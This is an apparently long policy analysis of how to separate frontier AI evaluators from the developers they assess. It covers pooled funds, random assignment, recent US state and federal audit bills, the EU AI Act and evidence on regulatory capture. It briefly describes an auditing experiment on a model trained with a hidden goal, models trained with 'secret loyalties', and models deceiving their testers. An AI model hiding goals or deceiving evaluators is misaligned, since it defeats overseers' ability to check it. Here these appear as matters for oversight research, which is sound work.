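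Re-checks could work for some AI evaluations. A second team could repeat a random fifth of the tests on the same version of the model, with the same tools and the same number of tokens. Because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, both teams would need to run enough attempts to tell whether the first team skewed its results or the difference was due to chance. The developer would also have to keep the tested version available.

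A judgement that a model is unlikely to undermine human control is much harder to re-check. Nobody can measure that risk again the way an engineering college can test the same waste pipe. A catastrophe would reveal some mistakes too late, and the absence of one would prove little. If *q* were only 0.01 in the invented example, *R* would have to exceed $600 million to deter shading, far more than a small nonprofit could lose. For such judgements, it matters more to reduce *p* by taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer. A second team could also read the same evidence and write down its conclusion before seeing the first team's, which might expose biases the first team hadn't noticed.

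### A pooled fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at the time. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set minimum standards for evaluators and rotate them between developers. Evaluators would have a protected way to report interference.

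Even the lowest contribution would cover far more than the $400,000 of free credits that METR used in its inquiry into OpenAI's agents. But if the charge were based on capital spending, two developers with equally dangerous models could pay very different amounts, because Google builds data centres while Anthropic rents much of its computing. Basing the charge on total spending on computing, whether bought or rented, would avoid this.

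The fund would also be voluntary at first, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring in the founding members. A developer that disliked an evaluation could not dismiss the evaluator, but it could threaten to leave the fund or refuse access to its next model. That threat would recreate part of *p* by putting pressure on the fund's managers. A compulsory payment and a legal right of access would remove most of that pressure.

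### Ways to choose and pay evaluators

Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of money, including insurers, regulators and business customers. They don't recommend any yet because there is little evidence on how well they work, but they wanted progress towards a replacement by the end of 2026. The table compares the main options.

| Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Pressure that remains | Closest precedent |
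|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | Future fees and access | Company accounts |
| The developer and evaluator, by agreement | Donors | Future access, and the donors' own views | METR |
| A pooled fund | Developers, through a common charge | Threats to leave the fund or refuse access | None at this scale in AI |
| A regulator, at random | The developer, at a fixed price | Bribes or collusion, unless someone re-checks the work | Gujarat since 2015 |
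| Business customers | Business customers | Customers may want a particular answer | Investor-paid credit ratings |
| An insurer | The insurer | The insurer cares mainly about losses it has to cover | Boiler inspection |
| A government, using its own staff | Taxpayers | Political pressure and limited budgets | Britain's AISI |

Insurers look attractive as auditors because they lose money when they underestimate a risk, but their losses stop at the policy limit. Koivula and Tlaie point to German boiler inspection, which began when local businesses formed an association to inspect and insure boilers after a brewery explosion in 1865. Boilers explode one at a time, and an insurer can learn from each accident, but a disaster caused by AI could affect many countries at once and exceed the limit of any policy. An insurer that would pay out at most $1 billion has no direct financial reason to distinguish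 a possible $10 billion loss from a far larger one.

A business customer such as a bank might pay for a careful test of whether a model leaks the bank's data, but it has less reason to pay for research into risks that fall mainly on other people, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Customer fees are therefore a better way to fund product testing than work on the most serious safety questions.

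Random assignment at a fixed price has the strongest evidence behind it, but AI would need a modified version. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could do similar work, while only a few organisations can test a frontier model for deception or skill at hacking. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. A regulator could keep a list of qualified evaluators for each kind of risk and randomly appoint one from it for two or three years. If only one organisation qualified, random selection would be impossible, but the regulator could still fix the fee, guarantee access and have another team check part of the work.

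## How far do current laws and bills separate evaluators from developers?

Three American states now require the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on this requirement. Legislators have been slower to require outside checks on developers' work. California removed compulsory audits from its 2025 transparency law before passing it. New York passed an audit requirement as part of its RAISE Act, then dropped it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

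Illinois became the first state to require outside audits when its governor signed a law on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). From January 2028, a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an auditor every year.

The most detailed federal proposal, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would require a yearly outside audit much like the one in Illinois. The audit would apply to frontier developers that, over three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion would also need continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation (IVO), an outside body with a federal licence.

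Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed that it was still in committee in September, and MLex (2026) described federal legislation as stalled that month.

California signed two laws on 9 September. *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026) sets up a system to designate independent verification organizations, and *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) creates a register of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to hire a verification organization or an auditor.

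| | Yearly audit, Illinois and FRONTIER Act | IVO, FRONTIER Act | Registered auditor or IVO, California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate? | Any competent third party | A body with a federal licence | Anyone on the state register; IVOs also need a designation |
| Are shareholdings barred? | Yes, in both directions | Not expressly, but the IVO must be independent of the AI industry | Only if they could reasonably be expected to impair independence |
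| Who chooses? | The developer | The developer, from licensed bodies | The developer, if it wants an audit |
| Who pays? | The developer may, but not according to the result | Not stated; the IVO must report its funding | The developer may; an IVO's pay can't depend on the result |
| Who sees the report first? | The developer | The developer and the government, at the same time | The developer |
| What access is guaranteed? | Everything reasonably necessary | Everything reasonably necessary, on request | None |
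| What can a bad evaluator lose? | Future work, but no licence | Its licence | Its registration or designation |

### Audits of a developer's own promises

The Illinois audit and the federal yearly audit both check whether a developer has kept its own promises. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) lists the subjects a framework must cover, such as how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, but lets the developer set the thresholds. A company with lax thresholds could pass its audit every year. The FRONTIER Act would let a new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, set minimum requirements for frameworks, so passing the federal audit could mean more.

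Both texts forbid a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. This is stricter than the control test in Europe's electricity directive, because even a non-voting share counts as a financial interest. OpenAI could not use Promptfoo, the testing company it bought, as its auditor.

But the ban covers only the two parties to the audit. It would not stop another developer from hiring Promptfoo, so a developer's subsidiary could audit that developer's competitor. The ban also applies to the auditing organisation but not expressly to its staff. If an employee owned shares in the developer, the audit report would have to disclose the conflict of interest, but the texts don't automatically exclude that employee from the audit. Brundage and colleagues would exclude them from leading it.

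Neither text defines "financial interest". Accenture earns money by helping companies adopt Claude, which might count as a financial interest in Anthropic. The free credits that developers give METR might count too. A literal reading might even disqualify a large accounting firm because its pension fund owned a few Google shares. Regulators or courts would have to settle these cases.

Auditors' qualifications caused more argument in Illinois. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported that state senator Curran complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor. Amendments then required auditors to have relevant competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Anthropic, which will have to undergo these audits, was among those that requested or recommended changes. TechNet,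 an industry group, still objected that private auditors would make highly subjective judgements without national standards.

In both systems the auditor reports to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. DLA Piper notes that Illinois gives no state body an explicit right to see the full report. The FRONTIER Act is inconsistent on this. Its audit clause gives officials the redacted report, but a later clause requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the under secretary an unredacted copy. If the later clause applies to audits, the government could check whether a developer had used a trade secrecy claim to redact a serious criticism.

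### What a federal licence would require

To get a licence, an IVO would have to demonstrate "its independence from the artificial intelligence industry", which is a broader requirement than independence from one client. This requirement would probably exclude Promptfoo, whichever developer wanted to hire it, and could also exclude an evaluator owned by a chipmaker or cloud company that sells to developers.

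The bill doesn't specify how much income an IVO can earn from developers and still count as independent. It gives the under secretary 180 days to write conflict-of-interest rules and requires IVOs to report where their money comes from. It prohibits paying by results only for yearly audits, so the under secretary would need to add a prohibition for IVOs. Reading independence strictly would be awkward, since an IVO whose clients all develop frontier models would depend on the industry for all its income. A donor-funded evaluator might avoid this problem by working for free, because the bill requires developers to "retain" an IVO but doesn't expressly require them to pay it.

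A very strict test could also delay the whole system, because the duty to hire an IVO begins a year after the under secretary licenses the first one with room for a client. If nobody qualified, the duty would never begin. The bill reduces this risk by letting an IVO subcontract specialised work, such as tests for deception, to organisations that follow the same conflict-of-interest rules, though the IVO would remain responsible for the result.

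### What an IVO could see and report

An IVO would judge whether a developer's precautions are acceptable, not just whether the developer follows its framework. Precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with certain weapons, commit a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

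That standard leaves a lot to judgement. Two honest IVOs could agree on a model's abilities but disagree about how much good it would do, so it is hard to show that either was too lenient.

The assessment would cover internal use as well as public release, unlike the neutrality rules and application bans discussed earlier. An IVO could examine how a developer's staff use an unreleased model to build the next one.

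The developer would have to give the IVO timely access to unredacted records, systems and staff. Any security rules it imposed would have to be narrowly designed to protect confidential information. The report would have to describe any material limit on the IVO's work. When METR investigated OpenAI's agents, OpenAI chose which week the inquiry would cover. The bill would make it harder for OpenAI to refuse a request for records from another week if the IVO reasonably needed them.

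At least every six months, the IVO would send its report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have seven days to say whether the plan was adequate. If new information undermined an earlier finding, the IVO would have seven days to send a supplementary report. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to notify the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then order the developer to suspend development or use of the model.

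Simultaneous reporting prevents a developer from hiding a bad result, but doesn't stop it from replacing the IVO afterwards. The bill sets no minimum length for an engagement and doesn't require the developer to justify a change of IVO. In the auditor's test, *p*, the added chance that the evaluator loses its client by reporting honestly, would therefore stay above zero.

The bill's redaction rules would help officials in disputes like the one over METR's redacted report on Anthropic. The under secretary and the attorney general could demand an IVO's complete report and supporting material, and the under secretary could also decide whether a redaction in the public version went too far. The public would still see only the redacted version and could not use freedom of information law to get the rest.

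### When an IVO gets it wrong

A licensed IVO would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. It could be sued only for deaths or serious injuries caused by its wilful misconduct, not for property damage. The plaintiff would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. An IVO that had followed the bill and the under secretary's rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

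The practical case for immunity is that a small nonprofit would probably refuse the work if it might have to pay for a catastrophe, which could cause billions of dollars of damage. But immunity also removes one reason for an evaluator to be careful. The bill forbids an IVO to knowingly misrepresent its findings, yet the fines in that part apply only to developers, and the main formal penalty for an IVO is losing its licence.

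The under secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified didn't meet the standard, even without proof that the IVO had been dishonest. The IVO could keep its licence only by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the failure occurred because the developer didn't carry out that remedy. An IVO would therefore have good reason to report every weakness it noticed, although a very long list could hide the serious ones.

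Suppose an IVO has three clients and expects $20 million in future fees from each. Losing its licence would cost it $60 million, the same invented penalty as in the previous section's example, where reporting honestly cost an average of $6 million. At those figures, the expected penalty for shading a report would exceed the gain only if the chance of being caught were above 10%.

The under secretary could raise that chance by ordering an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, much like the re-checks in Gujarat. The bill lets the under secretary require "a licensed IVO" to do this. If that includes an IVO the developer didn't hire, this is the only place where the government could choose the evaluator. But the under secretary doesn't have to order these assessments, and the bill doesn't say who would pay for them.

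It would, however, require Congress's audit office to report every year on whether the market had enough IVOs and whether they were independent of the industry.

### California's voluntary system

The first versions of SB 813 gave developers a strong incentive to use an outside evaluator, because certification would have been a defence in court if the model hurt someone. A later version weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the victim could try to rebut. In the enacted law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. The weaker protection gives developers less reason to hire an evaluator, but also less reason to look for a lenient one.

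By January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must write the criteria for designating IVOs. It must consider whether an IVO's operations and management are independent of the company it assesses, but the law doesn't list financial independence as a factor. The law requires only that an IVO's financial relationships not affect its judgement, and it allows the assessed company to pay market rates. An evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer could still qualify if the agency was satisfied with its safeguards.

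AB 1405 sets more specific rules for audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out these audits. They may not review systems they helped to design, and nobody may negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. For 12 months, someone who left Anthropic for an auditing firm could not audit anything they had been materially responsible for at Anthropic. An earlier draft would also have stopped auditors from joining a company within a year of auditing it, but the enacted law lets them accept a job as soon as the audit is over.

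The law also bars an auditor with any financial, business or other relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. This standard is vaguer than the Illinois ban on financial interests but can cover more situations. It might apply to a marriage between an auditor and a director, or to a commercial partnership like Accenture's. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead.

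Under AB 1405, the audit report goes to the audited company, which doesn't have to publish it or send it to the state. The bill gives the auditor no right of access, but the report must describe important gaps in access. The agency can investigate complaints and can remove an auditor from the register after giving the auditor a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

OpenAI supported both laws. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. For now, the laws mostly regulate audits that another law already requires or a company has already chosen to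 have.

### The Massachusetts proposal

Massachusetts may go further than Illinois by requiring evaluators to test the models themselves. A measure the state Senate passed on 24 July would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess whether their models pose catastrophic risks, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. CFi.CN's *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (2026) reports that developers would have to publish the results, but the state could not use them to halt development. Developers would still hire their evaluators, so more frequent testing alone would not make the evaluators more independent.

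Anthropic supports the Massachusetts bill. OpenAI prefers yearly audits like those in Illinois and warned legislators against "fragmented oversight" across the country, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI also argued that the bill's frequent reviews would delay models that help defend against cyberattacks.

It is difficult to set how often reviews should happen. METR finished reviewing Anthropic's August risk report nearly four months after the date the report covered. If reviews were due every four months, an evaluator working at that speed would finish one shortly before the next was due. But with a yearly audit, a developer could release several models before the audit took place.

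The measure may never become law. It is part of a large economic development bill, and the House passed its own version without any rules for frontier AI. Mendelsohn (2026) explains in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that negotiators from the two chambers have been working on a compromise since 30 July. They were still negotiating on 3 December. If they don't agree by the end of the session on 5 January 2027, supporters will have to start again.

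Congress could also override the Illinois law. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for auditing or independent verification of catastrophic risks, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, which lists the Illinois law among the statutes the clause targets. Developers would then answer to one set of rules, but states could no longer try stricter forms of separation, such as assigning evaluators at random.

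### Europe's two routes

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for "systemic" risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole. It doesn't require them to hire an outside evaluator. Under a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025, developers should use qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar to another already known to be safe enough, or they have searched and can't find anyone suitable. The developer chooses the evaluator, as in the American texts.

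The act also lets the European Commission bypass the developer's choice. A scientific panel of experts, who must be independent of AI developers, can alert the Commission's AI Office to a suspected systemic risk. The Commission can then evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, including panel members, to do it. It can demand access to the model and fine a developer that refuses.

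In Europe, a public body can appoint evaluators, which separates them from developers more fully than anything in the FRONTIER Act does. But this power is for investigating particular concerns, and most models may never undergo such an evaluation. For routine testing, Europe still relies on evaluators that developers choose.

### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Without licences, new evaluators could enter the market more easily, and no official could favour some over others. But officials also could not revoke an evaluator's licence after a bad assessment.

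In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed making outside testing compulsory and placing evaluators inside developers. METR's staff already work this way at Anthropic by invitation. Even if a law made such access compulsory, the evaluators' independence would depend on who appointed them.

### Do any of the texts reach compute?

These American texts apply ownership separation only to evaluators. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act's rules for its yearly audit forbid financial interests outright, while federal IVOs and California's auditors face broader but less definite tests of independence. All of the texts let developers choose their evaluators in routine cases, and none sets up a common fund or a fixed fee. Unlike Ramzanali's cloud bill, none would make a cloud company sell its stake in a developer or treat rival developers equally.

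The FRONTIER Act does affect compute providers in a smaller way, by requiring developers to disclose their major owners. A privately held developer would have to tell the under secretary who owns 5% or more of it, which would cover Microsoft's stake in OpenAI and Google's in Anthropic. The threshold rises to 50% for publicly traded companies, so once Anthropic's shares were trading, it would no longer have to disclose Google's stake of about 14%.

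The second effect could matter more in an emergency. An order to suspend a model would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone else who knowingly took part in the forbidden activity. A cloud company that knew about the order and kept running the training might therefore be violating it too, even if it owned no stake in the developer.

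## Would separation prevent capture or move it?

Capture happens when an overseer comes to serve the companies it oversees, or some other interested party, instead of the public. Barring developers from owning evaluators closes one route to capture, but other routes don't depend on ownership. Under a licensing system, the official who grants the licences could also be captured.

Some economists once thought capture almost inevitable. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews George Stigler and Sam Peltzman's approach, in which regulation tends to favour small groups with a lot at stake because they organise more easily than the public. Moss and Carpenter reply that capture is a matter of degree and that the older view no longer has compelling evidence behind it. AI still looks vulnerable to capture, which *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues is more likely where technology changes fast,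 regulators know less than companies, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

Later models have three levels. A legislature relies on an agency for information about a firm, and the firm can reward the agency for hiding it. In AI, the three levels could be a regulator, an evaluator and a developer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bad report would cost the developer $1 billion and that each dollar it spends on favours, such as contracts, access or jobs, is worth 20 cents to the evaluator. The developer could then offer favours worth up to $200 million to the evaluator. If new rules cut the value of each dollar to 5 cents, the favours it could offer would be worth at most $50 million to the evaluator.

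### Jobs, information and shared views

The best evidence on capture concerns future jobs. The American patent office assigns applications to examiners almost at random, so an examiner can't pick the easy ones from a favoured company. The working paper *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* found that examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. It also found that examiners were lenient towards firms that might hire them, and that the extra patents were of lower quality. An examiner's work resembles an evaluator's, since both judge technical claims using evidence that comes largely from the party making them.

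Officials will even give up pay to protect their job prospects. American federal employees who earn above a threshold may not contact their former agency about its business for a year after leaving. *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) found staff clustering just below the threshold in 33 agencies. On average, 49% of them accepted a pay cut of about $6,400 to stay below it. When the rule first applied to the SEC in 2014, its lawyers above the threshold had fewer outside options and enforced the law more strictly. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found similar clustering among congressional staff.

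In De Chiara and Schwarz's model in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, a company can influence regulators without an explicit deal, because publicly hiring friendly ones shows those still in office that it rewards friendliness. But job moves can also spread expertise. Financial firms' share prices rose by about 0.6% on average when they hired former regulators, according to *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017), and investors may have valued the new executives' knowledge as much as their influence. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) therefore recommends different limits for different agencies and roles.

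Capture can also happen through lobbying. *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions* found that American regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement action against banks that lobbied. These banks were riskier than other banks and performed worse, which makes it less likely that regulators spared them because they had shown good evidence of how they managed risk. But some evidence suggests that only well-governed banks benefit from lobbying, so the explanation isn't settled.

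An overseer that depends on a company for information may miss problems even if it has no wish to help the company. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describe an experiment in which auditors searched for a goal that researchers had hidden in a model. Auditors with the model's weights and training data found the goal, but a team that could only question the model did not.

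Capture through shared views is the hardest kind to measure because an evaluator who has absorbed a developer's assumptions behaves much like one persuaded by good evidence. The psychological research on auditors described earlier suggests that this bias is real, but there is no estimate of its size comparable to those for jobs and lobbying.

### Few clients for a separate evaluator

The FRONTIER Act would require only "very large" developers to hire an IVO. To count as very large, a developer must have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with its affiliates, must meet the bill's revenue and spending tests over three years. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, estimates that roughly five companies qualify.

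That is a reasonable minimum. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models?* lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. All but Mistral and DeepSeek probably spend enough to qualify. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, although the part spent on serving users wouldn't count as development. xAI could count the revenue of its owner, SpaceX.

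Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia are also rich enough to qualify, so whether they do depends on whether they have trained a large enough model. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists Microsoft, Nvidia and China's ByteDance among developers with enough hardware for large-scale training. Five to eight American companies would therefore plausibly qualify, and perhaps a few Chinese ones if they do enough business in the United States.

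With five equal clients, an evaluator would get 20% of its fees from each, which is above the 10% and 15% limits discussed earlier. With eight, it could meet the 15% limit but not the 10% one. Even these figures are for a single evaluator that serves every developer. The table shows what happens if several evaluators divide the work as evenly as possible, each developer hires one of them, and all fees are equal.

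| Number of evaluators | Share of fees from each client, five developers | Share of fees from each client, eight developers |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 12.5% |
| Two | 33% for one evaluator, 50% for the other | 25% |
| Four | 50% for one evaluator, 100% for the other three | 50% |

More competition thus makes each evaluator more dependent on each client. Other income would help, but if two developers each paid $20 million, an evaluator would need about $93 million from other sources, for a total of about $133 million, to keep each developer at 15% of its income.

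A limit on each client's share of fees also doesn't address interests that developers have in common. If all eight wanted evaluators to be lenient about acceptable risk, an evaluator that got 12.5% of its fees from each would still get all its fees from companies that wanted this.

The number of clients could also fall, because the bill lets the under secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King argues that Congress should cover any frontier developer that passes either the revenue or the spending test. That would add companies that spend heavily but don't yet earn much revenue.

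### Are developers' own proposals a form of capture?

Developers can also influence the rules before any evaluator starts work. Two union leaders called an earlier draft of the federal bill a "giveaway to the AI industry", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). One of their objections was that it would block state laws.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds a similar imbalance in a proposal by OpenAI, which describes how federal law would override state law in far more detail than it describes the institutions that would assess developers. If Congress overrode state law quickly but set up those institutions slowly, developers could escape state audits well before federal evaluators were ready.

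A related risk is that the FRONTIER Act's limits on state law could remain even if a court struck down its transparency duties. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that nothing ties those limits to the Act's new federal duties.

An audit requirement can also be too weak to matter. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is New York City's 2021 law on AI hiring tools, whose audit requirement seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

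Supporters of these rules can answer that a company's approval doesn't make a rule bad. Large firms that want to capture regulation often seek rules that burden smaller competitors, but the IVO requirement would apply only to the largest developers. Part of the technology industry also opposes it, including the trade group NetChoice, which criticised the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and said it could put trade secrets at risk. Anthropic has proposed a testing system modelled on the FAA, which a company that wanted no oversight would be unlikely to propose. But the FAA's history with Boeing shows that such a regulator can come to rely too heavily on the companies it supervises.

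A single proposal can contain clauses that benefit developers, such as overriding state law or letting them choose their evaluators, and clauses that burden them, such as compulsory outside access. The charge of capture is therefore more convincing against the clauses that benefit developers.

### Evaluators who share a movement

Curi reported that critics had singled out some evaluators, including people at METR, for close ties to AI companies and to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for the most effective ways to do good. Many of the movement's members consider AI a serious threat to humanity. Some White House officials and AI executives also thought existing safety groups were too closely tied to the leading developers.

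These ties could cause opposite errors. An evaluator who already expects a catastrophe may overestimate a model's danger, while one whose friends built the model may underestimate it. METR's October review of Anthropic doesn't fit either pattern neatly, because METR agreed that the risk was low but strongly criticised the company's evidence.

The field has always been small, which explains the ties, but people in a small community can still share a blind spot. Excluding everyone connected to effective altruism would also remove many of the people who have spent the longest studying how models deceive their testers.

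The alternatives have their own conflicts of interest. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients and depends on government work. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers could review one another's models. Rivals would have reason to look hard for faults, but also to exaggerate them and copy what they saw. A regulator could instead appoint reviewers who disagree about the risks of AI and have them publish any disagreements that remain.

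### Capture by the government

Government evaluators don't need developers' fees, but they answer to politicians. Dillingham and colleagues worry about "secret loyalties", where someone trains a model to advance a particular person's or institution's interests. Federal testers have good reason to look for loyalty to a developer or a foreign government, but much less reason to look for loyalty to the president, because they work in the executive branch.

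The executive branch could also pressure a developer to create such a loyalty. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier developers. Other departments license chip exports and bring antitrust cases. A developer might even bias its models without being asked, hoping for faster approvals or better contracts.

Dillingham and colleagues give no example of an administration doing this to an AI model, so their argument rests on incentives and past pressure in other industries. They propose an evaluator under Congress with a legal right to test the models the government uses. It would be freer to look for loyalty to the president, but it might be less eager to do so when the president's party controlled Congress.

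Moving the tests to private IVOs would not remove this pressure. The under secretary who licensed them would have no fixed term and would not need Senate confirmation, and the bill provides no money for the office. An administration that disliked an IVO's findings could put pressure on the official who controlled its licence.

A government could also serve the interests of industries that AI threatens, which *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says include education, health care and law. The paper argues against a central regulator partly because these industries might capture it. But private evaluators that need a government licence are only partly protected from this pressure, because the same industries could lobby over the licensing rules.

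### Evaluators who profit from more testing

Licensed evaluators would also gain from compulsory testing. Under the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, each IVO would decide how often to assess its client, with a minimum of once every six months. If the IVO charged for each report, it would decide how much of its service the client had to buy. Established IVOs would benefit from licensing rules that newcomers found hard to meet. The bill provides for expert panels to advise on licences, and the field is so small that many suitable panel members might work for existing IVOs.

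A client could replace an IVO that tested too often, so each IVO would also have a reason to be lenient with its own clients. IVOs might therefore lobby together for more compulsory tests and still compete to make those tests undemanding. A fixed yearly fee would remove the reward for unnecessary reports, but the IVO would then bear the cost of every extra test.

Some promoters of IVOs would not earn money from them. Fathom, a nonprofit that helped develop the idea, is funded by philanthropists and accepts no corporate donations. It could still become attached to a system it has spent years promoting.

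### What the safeguards cost

Fathom and King both favour competing evaluators. King expects developers to avoid evaluators that are slow, incompetent or expensive, and relies on the threat of losing a licence to keep the rest rigorous. But developers might also avoid strict evaluators, and an evaluator that is only mildly lenient may never lose its licence.

Competition also spreads scarce experts thinly. Four evaluators would each need people who understand biological weapons, hacking and deception. The bill lets IVOs subcontract such work, so several competitors could rely on the same few specialists. A single evaluator would use those specialists more efficiently, and developers couldn't play it off against a rival, but there would be no replacement if it failed.

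Waiting periods before job moves reduce the pool of available evaluators. Suppose 60 people can evaluate frontier models and 12 of them left a developer in the past year. A one-year ban on all evaluation work would exclude a fifth of the pool, and a two-year ban would exclude two-fifths if people had been leaving at the same rate. Barring people only from reviewing their former employer would reduce the pool much less. Brundage and colleagues propose a milder rule that lets recent employees help with an audit but not lead it. They acknowledge that this could fail if the lead held the title while a recent employee did the real work, and they suggest requiring leads to sign their findings.

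Waiting periods may also reduce leniency less than better detection would. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimated that extending the federal restriction from one year to two would reduce leniency by 0.5% and the supply of staff by 0.13%. Doubling the chance of catching and reprimanding lenient officials would reduce leniency by 50% and the supply of staff by 4.1%. By these estimates, detection reduces leniency about three times as much for each recruit lost. Waiting periods do less partly because officials can avoid them by keeping their pay below the threshold. But leniency is harder to detect in AI, where many findings depend on judgement.

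A public register of evaluators' shareholdings, former employers and advisory work would take little of their time. It could help a regulator choose reviewers with ties to different organizations, but it couldn't supply experts without ties if there were none. Friendships would also be hard to list without intruding on people's private lives.

Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation and would need government approval for its standards. This body would need skilled inspectors and would probably have to recruit them from the evaluators or developers. It could be captured in the same ways. In 2019 the SEC fined KPMG $50 million, partly because the firm had used confidential information about which of its audits the American audit board planned to inspect. Former board employees who had joined KPMG helped it obtain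 the information.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) would need fewer AI experts for its yearly review, since its staff could trace money and job moves without testing a model. As Congress's audit office, it would also be outside the department that grants the licences. It would check the IVOs' independence and look for barriers to new ones. But its first report would be due within a year of the bill becoming law, when there might be few IVOs to examine.

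The GAO could only make recommendations, but a critical report would make it harder to ignore a material change that had compromised an IVO's independence. The bill would require the under secretary to revoke the IVO's licence after finding such a change. A New York State Senate bill would give the reviewer more power. The state office that accredits evaluators would have to review its own rules every year and update them where necessary, for example when the market for evaluators changes.
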